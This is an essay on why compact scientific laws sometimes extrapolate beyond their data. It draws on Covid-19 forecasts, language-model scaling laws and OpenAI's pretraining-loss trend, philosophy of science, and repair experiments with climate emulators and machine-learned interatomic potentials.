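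In spring 2020, the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington modelled daily Covid-19 deaths with a bell curve. *Descriptive understanding and prediction in COVID-19 modelling* traces this choice to Farr's law and notes that the outbreak in Wuhan had looked roughly symmetrical. On 8 April, IHME forecast 60,415 American deaths by 4 August, with an upper limit of about 127,000, but the actual number was over 150,000. In many places, deaths stayed near their peak for a while and then fell more slowly than they had risen.

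Wuhan's cases had fallen under a very strict lockdown, and most other places had looser rules. A bell curve has no term for how often people meet, so fitting it to the rise in deaths couldn't show how fast they would fall under different rules. In early May, IHME added a model of infection and raised its forecast to about 134,000 deaths, though it also had another month of data by then.

A mechanism doesn't guarantee a good forecast either. *A model for the spread of infectious diseases compatible with case data* points out that mechanistic models need an infection rate, which nobody knows for a new virus. *COVID-19 pandemic and Farr's law*, from 2020, argued for simple prediction models partly because complex ones had performed poorly outside the regions they were built for. That criticism is fair, but the simple curve built for Wuhan also performed poorly in the United States.

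### Power laws for language models

Language models first learn by predicting text, a stage called pretraining. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that the usual measure of success is the loss, also called log-perplexity. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct token (a short piece of text), and its unit is the nat. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69 nats.

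As Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, describes, the loss falls as a power law when developers increase the model's size, the amount of data or the computing power. A widely used version, known as the Chinchilla law, is

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens and the other letters are fitted constants. With the original exponents of 0.34 and 0.28, multiplying $N$ or $D$ by ten roughly halves its term. The next tenfold increase halves what is left, so it reduces the loss by only about half as much.

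Laws of this kind can extrapolate a long way. The Delphi project trained a series of models by one fixed recipe and published its forecast for the largest in advance. According to FriendliAI's *About Delphi*, the forecast was within 0.2% of the final loss, using 300 times less computation than the training run itself. *Meta Models* (2026) compared several ways of predicting the seven largest runs from 81 smaller ones:

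| Method | Average error on the larger runs (nats) |
|---|---|
| Delphi team's own forecast | 0.0182 |
| Chinchilla law fitted to the small runs | 0.149 |
| XGBoost, a black box built from decision trees | 0.128 |
| TabPFN, a neural network for tables of data | 0.053 |
| TabPFN correcting the Chinchilla law | 0.0093 |

The two black-box models used on their own ranked between the two scaling-law forecasts in accuracy. So this test doesn't favour compact laws as a group, although the best forecast started from one.

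In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published a much less controlled record, the company's pretraining losses going back to GPT-3.5, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, then analysed the 13 models' losses, which OpenAI had measured on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the losses. The loss fell by about 0.022 nats a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

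A standard scaling law relates loss to model size, data and computation, while METR's graph shows loss against time. The law would suggest a slowdown if computing power kept growing at a steady rate. But if OpenAI suddenly trained much larger models, the loss could fall faster every year while still following the law exactly. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training computation, which would be a much better test.

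That may be part of what happened. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research and spare computing power at once. The commenter calls this the "null hypothesis to beat" but doesn't claim it is certain.

Changes in the training recipe could also have changed the law's constants. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with each year's published methods and datasets. Between 2019 and 2025, better data reduced the computation needed for a given performance by a factor of 12, and better model designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Those figures may not hold for models as large as OpenAI's, but they show how much can change while the formula stays the same.

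Some of the break could be an artefact. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions a concern that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, perhaps without correcting for it. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change would hide some of the earlier progress and exaggerate the later speed-up. According to Techkoll, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the speed-up is less clear.

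The scaling law probably didn't fail here. Its unstated conditions changed, and the assumption that loss would continue along the line it had followed since 2022 was wrong. The law can fail when a network is far too large for its data. It implies that, with a fixed amount of data, a larger model always has a lower loss, but such a network can start to memorise the data, and its loss on new text then rises. The runs used to fit the law had trained on each piece of text about once.

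The link between loss and usefulness has a similar hidden condition. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Techkoll reports Kaplan's finding that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly improved Anthropic's models but hardly changed their loss. A forecast of ability based on loss, made before that stage became important, would have been too low.

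### What has to stay the same

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright has argued since the 1980s that physical laws describe real events accurately only in special arrangements. Newton's law of gravitation predicts a planet's motion well because planets are heavy and move through nearly empty space. It predicts poorly where a banknote will land on a windy day, even though gravity pulls on the banknote too. Cartwright calls an arrangement stable enough to produce regular behaviour a nomological machine. The solar system is a natural example, and Delphi's fixed training recipe is an artificial one.

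In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the American philosopher James Woodward calls a relation invariant if it continues to hold under some range of changes to its variables, even if not under all of them. Newton's law is invariant over an enormous range of masses and distances, so astronomers could apply it to an unknown planet. A scaling law is invariant when developers change the size of a model but keep the training recipe.

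The Titius–Bode rule fails Woodward's test of whether a relationship still holds when someone changes its input. Its input is a planet's place in a list, and moving Neptune inwards wouldn't make any other planet move to restore the pattern. The epidemic bell curve's input is the date, which nobody can change, and its formula leaves out how often people meet, which they can change. A conceptual river model does better because extra rain does fill the water stores it represents, although its fitted drainage rates might no longer hold after a dam is built.

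Together, the two accounts show that a short law works in new conditions if the relation it states still holds and no influence it omits becomes important. The second requirement was not met for Mercury, and neither was met for the bell curves.

Some of these failures were easier to anticipate than others. Nobody in 1840 could have listed relativity among the conditions that Newton's law left out, so critics could object that such omissions are easy to name afterwards. But doctors knew in the 1980s that AIDS followed infection by years, and a forecaster could have seen that the curve did not include infections. Woodward's test can at least identify a formula that gives no reason to expect it to hold beyond its data.

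Even a clear failure of a compact law doesn't necessarily favour black boxes, because the better replacement may also be compact. Einstein's theory replaced Newton's, and its equations are also short, though much harder to work with. A flexible model trained on planetary positions before 1915 might have learned Mercury's extra 43 arcseconds of precession per century, but that alone wouldn't have let it predict how light bends near the Sun, as Einstein's theory correctly did.

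### Laws that nobody remembers

These examples were chosen in hindsight, so they can't be used to estimate how often compact laws fail. Textbooks include the laws that survived and a few failures that make good stories, but most formulas that were fitted and soon abandoned left little trace. One of the remembered failures is Johannes Kepler's 1596 scheme, which explained the spacing of the six known planets by nesting the five regular solids between their orbits. There are only five such solids, so the scheme had no place for Uranus.

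When enough people propose rules, a worthless one can predict a few new cases by chance. Suppose such a rule has a one-in-ten chance of landing close to each newly discovered planet. It then has a one-in-a-hundred chance of being right twice in a row. Among 200 such rules, about two would match the record that the Titius–Bode rule had in 1801, and astronomers would remember those two.

Even Newton's law of gravitation has a less impressive record when we include forgotten failures. Le Verrier used the law to infer two unseen planets, and only one existed. In the early 20th century, Percival Lowell used small irregularities in Uranus's motion to predict a ninth planet of nearly seven Earth masses. Clyde Tombaugh found Pluto in 1930 about six degrees from one of Lowell's predicted positions, but its mass is only 0.2% of the Earth's. The irregularities disappeared once astronomers had a better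 value for Neptune's mass, so Pluto's closeness to the predicted position was a coincidence. The law was right for Uranus, but this failure shows that a correct law can still produce bad predictions when its inputs are wrong.

A fair count of how often compact laws succeed beyond their data would need forecasts recorded before anyone knew the outcome, including those that proved badly wrong. Delphi's forecast was recorded in advance, but a single forecast can't establish a success rate. From April 2020, the US Covid-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts from dozens of teams in a common format and kept the inaccurate ones too. Few other fields have comparable records of forecasts from their compact laws.

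## Repairs that add physical structure or wider data

Repair experiments are more informative about why compact laws succeed beyond their data than a record of forecasts, which even if perfect would show only how often they succeed. In a repair experiment, researchers take a black box that fails outside its training regime, change one or two things about it, and test it again. Comparing Newton's law with a neural network can't show which difference matters, because the two differ in length, readability and physical content all at once.

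These experiments bear on three rival explanations. First, readability itself might help, because people can spot and reject a formula that will extrapolate badly. Second, the benefit might come from constraints on how a model can behave where it has no data, and readable laws might do well only because they tend to have such constraints. Third, models might fail mainly because of gaps in their data, so that wider coverage turns extrapolation into interpolation and a black box can do as well as a law.

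### Inputs that change little as the climate warms

In *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning* (2021), Beucler, Gentine and colleagues trained networks to estimate how small-scale processes such as storms heat and moisten each column of air in a climate model. They trained the networks on simulations of an ocean-covered planet 4 K colder than a reference climate, then tested them on one 4 K warmer than the reference.

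Warm air can hold much more water vapour than cold air, so absolute humidity in the warm climate often far exceeds any value in the cold one. The researchers replaced it with relative humidity, the amount of water vapour in the air as a fraction of the maximum it can hold, which stays mostly between 0 and 1 in both climates. They also replaced temperature with the buoyancy of air rising from near the surface, and the heat carried by evaporation with a quantity that depends mainly on the wind. They kept the training simulations and the outputs the same. They made the same changes to the inputs of a linear regression, which multiplies each input by a fitted weight and adds up the results.

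| Mean squared error (W²/m⁴) | Cold climate, validation data | Climate 8 K warmer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, original inputs | 288 | 759 |
| Network, original inputs | 172 | 2,167 |
| Linear regression, new inputs | 295 | 671 |
| Network, new inputs | 169 | 422 |

With the original inputs, the linear regression does worse than the network in the cold climate and far better in the warm one. With the new inputs, the network does better in both. The same thing happened when Beucler and colleagues trained on the warm planet and tested on the cold one, and when they used a planet with continents. The network's flexibility was therefore harmful only when the inputs went outside the training range, much as the pendulum network failed with $L$ as its input and succeeded with $\sqrt{L}$.

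The repaired network is hardly easier to interpret. An analysis of its inputs showed that the heating it predicts at a given height now depends mostly on conditions near that height instead of on the whole column. A physicist can make more sense of that, but still can't work out a prediction by hand. The linear regression is easier to interpret, but with thousands of weights it is not really compact.

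The researchers chose the new inputs partly by testing them in the reference climate, so the method used some information from a climate warmer than its training data. The tests also checked only single estimates from correct conditions, not whether errors would build up over a long simulation. The new inputs address only a change in temperature. When the researchers moved from the cold ocean planet to a cold planet with continents, the linear regression with its original inputs had a lower error (242) than the network with new ones (297). Standard techniques against overfitting reduced the network's error to 224, but the linear regression still had the lower error on the equivalent test with warm planets.

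### Crude formulas as teachers

Zheng and Fung (2026) used an embedded-atom formula to stop learned potentials from assigning low energies to impossible arrangements of atoms (*Improving Reliability of Machine Learned Interatomic Potentials with Physics-Informed Pretraining*). They fitted the formula to DFT data, distorted the known structures (partly by pulling close atoms closer together), and used the formula to calculate energies and forces for the distorted structures. They trained networks first on these quickly computed labels and then on the DFT data as usual, without changing the network designs or the DFT data.

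They ran 100 simulations for each network and counted those in which atoms overlapped or moved far more than they should. The table covers compounds of lithium, manganese, phosphorus and oxygen at 1,000 K and fixed volume, with only 10% of the usual DFT data.

| Failed simulations out of 100 | Overlapping atoms, before → after | Excessive movement, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| TorchMD-NET | 70 → 11 | 98 → 40 |
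| M3GNet | 100 → 0 | 100 → 19 |

Improvements elsewhere were often smaller. On silica, M3GNet rarely failed even without pretraining, so pretraining changed little. On the compounds in the table, pretraining reduced M3GNet's force error from 0.085 to 0.065 eV/Å but roughly doubled its energy error, and on phosphorus the energy error nearly tripled. The paper's combined accuracy score obscures these larger energy errors because it gives energy very little weight.

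The formula that supplied the labels has a few dozen constants, and a person can read it. The networks trained on those labels gained some of the formula's good behaviour without becoming readable themselves. Zheng and Fung added physical labels and distorted structures together, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the physical constraints from the effect of wider data coverage.

An earlier experiment suggests that even very rough physics can help. In *Teachers that teach the irrelevant*, Yuan and Head-Gordon (2025) pretrained a network using classical formulas for single molecules, with the atoms displaced so far that an ordinary simulation would need a temperature of about 45,000 K to produce similar structures. In simulations of aspirin at 500 K, a network trained only on quantum calculations let bonds break within tens of picoseconds, which is not energetically possible. The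 pretrained network kept the molecule intact. More quantum data lowered the test error of the network without pretraining but did not make its simulations much more stable.

Pretraining also worked with a Lennard-Jones formula, which has the same two terms as the argon potential and represents very little of aspirin's chemistry, so accurate chemistry evidently wasn't necessary. It may have been enough to train the network on examples of badly distorted molecules with high energies.

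Developers sometimes add the Ziegler–Biersack–Littmark (ZBL) potential, a standard formula for the repulsion between atoms at very short distances, to a network that learns the remaining energy. Yuan and Head-Gordon found this ineffective for aspirin because the repulsion acts only at extremely short distances, and extending its range would interfere with predictions that are already accurate. The repulsion also can't prevent one of the failures they observed, in which a hydrogen atom drifts away from the molecule.

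Zheng and Fung also tried sharpness-aware minimization, which adds no physics or new data but favours network weights that remain accurate after small changes. For one simpler network, it reduced simulations with overlapping atoms from 89 to 7, while pretraining reduced them to 2. But for TorchMD-NET on phosphorus, it raised them from 9 to 25, so it isn't a dependable substitute.

### A bond formula with 22,193 constants

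Kohata started from a readable formula, the Tersoff potential, and made it more flexible. In Tersoff's version, the factor $b$ that weakens a bond's attraction depends on a single number describing the surroundings. Kohata's version for carbon replaces this number with a list of 256 numbers, $\hat{\boldsymbol\zeta}$, and its main term is

$$b = (1 + \lVert\hat{\boldsymbol\zeta}\rVert)^{-\sigma},$$

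where $\lVert\hat{\boldsymbol\zeta}\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squares and $\sigma$ is a fitted constant of at least 1. As in Tersoff's formula, $b$ is 1 for a bond with no competing neighbours and approaches zero as its surroundings become very crowded. A second term adds flexibility between these limits. As someone compresses the material, the attraction therefore weakens and repulsion takes over, even at densities missing from the data.

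A person can tell from the formula how atoms will behave when they are isolated or extremely crowded. But the carbon version has 22,193 adjustable constants, compared with about a dozen in Tersoff's original, and nobody could tell by reading it how strong a bond would be in an ordinary liquid.

On the silicon training data, the potential was about as accurate as two learned ones, with a force error of 76 meV/Å against 78 for ACE (unrelated to the climate model ACE2) and 83 for GAP. A better test of extrapolation used 3BPA, a flexible organic molecule. The potentials were trained on simulations at 300 K and then used to predict forces on the more distorted structures from hotter simulations.

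| Force error (meV/Å) | 300 K, as in training | 600 K | 1,200 K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohata's potential | 25.0 | 52.3 | 118.1 |
| ACE | 27.1 | 64.3 | 187.0 |
| MACE | 8.8 | 21.8 | 62.8 |

Kohata's lead over ACE grew from 8% to 37%. For energies, ACE was more accurate at 300 K (7.1 against 8.8 meV) but less accurate at 1,200 K (85 against 70 meV). MACE, a neural network without the bond formula, still had the smallest errors at every temperature. The bond formula slowed the growth of errors, but not enough to offset MACE's much smaller errors at the lowest temperature.

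The formula's clearest success was at high pressure. Kohata trained the formula and ACE on the same data, then simulated liquid carbon with each. At 50 GPa and 7,000 K, both reproduced the distances and angles between atoms found with DFT. At 500 and 1,000 GPa, the ACE simulations collapsed to an impossibly small volume, while the formula's simulations stayed stable and still agreed well with DFT. The test did not include MACE.

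The bond formula doesn't guarantee accuracy outside the training data. When Kohata pulled single atoms away from silicon surfaces, a situation missing from that data, the predicted energy changed smoothly but by the wrong amount. It is also unclear which parts of the design help it extrapolate. Kohata suggests the exponential dependence on distance, the limits on $b$, and the way the formula combines the effects of several neighbours, but didn't test them by removing one at a time. Kohata also notes that regularization and data normalization, which add no physics, have substantially improved other potentials' extrapolation on 3BPA.

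### Warm seas with little carbon dioxide

For climate models, researchers have separated the effect of a constraint from that of wider data more cleanly. So that ACE2 could learn the effects of sea temperature and carbon dioxide separately, Clark and colleagues ran nine new five-year simulations in which the two varied independently. The sea warmed by 1 K a year, while carbon dioxide jumped every 30 days to a random level between a quarter and four times a central value.

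They then trained networks with and without the new simulations, and with and without a rule that conserves energy. The rule adjusts the air temperature everywhere by the same amount after each six-hour step, so that the atmosphere's energy changes by the net amount entering it. Every network had the same design and was trained on 90 simulated years, fewer than the earlier models used.

With both changes, the global root-mean-square error in the temperature response to a 4 K warmer sea was 0.22 K, and the land warmed as it should. Networks trained without the new simulations predicted the response much less accurately. Their training data also included warm climates with two or four times as much carbon dioxide, but none with a warm sea and little carbon dioxide. The energy rule made no consistent difference in this test.

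When the researchers suddenly quadrupled carbon dioxide, requiring energy conservation did help networks without the new data, which warmed less abruptly but still too fast. With the new data, the network warmed at the right pace with or without the rule. It also roughly conserved energy without being forced to, so the rule was almost unnecessary in this case.

The repaired model is no more readable than before, and its success on the warmer sea is largely interpolation, because the new training simulations included sea warming of up to 5 K. Its long runs aren't fully reliable either. In one of four 1,000-year simulations, the climate suddenly shifted in year 506 and the planet warmed by 1.6 K over about eight years.

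### Which atoms to calculate next

Fine-tuning, or further training on a small amount of new data, is the equivalent repair for universal potentials that underestimate forces. Deng and colleagues used a single DFT calculation to make a correction that in effect multiplies the forces by one number. The correction is therefore very compact, even though the potential itself remains a black box. *Fine-Tuning Universal Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials* (2025) reports better generalization outside the training data in case studies ranging from battery materials to defects in metals.

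When rescaling isn't enough to correct an error, the choice of new data matters. In *Bias in Universal Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials and its Effects on Fine-Tuning*, Wong and Yang (2026) adapted a version of MACE trained on solid crystals to a liquid containing choline chloride, citric acid and metal ions. They compared two ways of collecting up to 50 structures for DFT calculations, with the same total simulation time. In the first, they took all the structures from simulations with the original potential. In the second, they retrained the potential after every nanosecond and used the retrained version to find the next structures.

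The original potential had an energy error of 21.2 meV per atom on 22 separate test structures. Training on 50 structures from the original potential's simulations reduced the error to 10.2 meV per atom, while training on 50 structures collected in rounds reduced it to 5.8. Training on 21 structures collected in rounds also gave a lower error than training on 50 from the original potential. Force errors were almost the same with both methods, but the potentials trained only on simulations from the original potential produced chemical reactions that don't exist.

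Wong and Yang explain that simulations run with the original potential sampled too narrow a range of arrangements to reveal many of its mistakes. The example is a single liquid, but it shows that the amount of data is a poor measure of coverage.

These data repairs all depend on physics, even though nobody added an equation to the network. The climate data came from SHiELD, a physics-based simulator, and the energies and forces came from DFT, a quantum calculation method. Both use known laws to calculate what happens under conditions that nobody had observed. The climate model also inherits SHiELD's errors, and the 0.22 K figure measures agreement with SHiELD, not with a real warmer world. Researchers who have only observations of the present climate can't repair a model this way.

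### How to separate the explanations

In experiments on climate models, some constraints seem to matter more than others once the data are wide enough. The energy rule became almost redundant, but when Beucler and colleagues trained networks on the cold and warm planets together, the new inputs still gave lower errors in about 95% of comparisons. The difference probably lies in how much each constraint rules out. A network can conserve energy and still put the heat in the wrong place. Relative humidity already takes into account how much vapour the air can hold at each temperature, so the network doesn't have to learn that from examples.

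Carbon would be a good subject for a more decisive comparison of Tersoff's original formula, Kohata's version, the same version without the limits on $b$, and MACE. Researchers could fit each model twice, first to the present carbon data and then to an equally large set that includes high-pressure structures, and compare all eight fits with DFT at 500 and 1,000 GPa. If the limits on $b$ are responsible for accurate extrapolation, Kohata's full version should beat the version without them when both are fitted to the present data. If data coverage is responsible, the wider data should make both versions and MACE accurate and nearly close the gap between them. Including Tersoff's formula would test whether being short and readable adds anything, though it may be too rigid to do well with either dataset.

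A formula's readability can't directly affect its predictions, so it needs a different kind of test. A network trained to copy the dark matter formula of Cranmer and colleagues over a wide enough range would predict dense halos about as well as the formula does, even though nobody could read the network. Readability can help only when people use it to make decisions, such as rejecting a formula that predicts a beam will bend backwards.

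To measure whether readability improves extrapolation, researchers could ask two groups of scientists to each choose one formula from the same set of candidates, all fitted to the same data. One group would see the formulas, while the other would see only their errors and lengths. The researchers would then test the choices on conditions outside the data. If the group that could read the formulas chose no better than the other, readability would have made no difference to extrapolation in that test.
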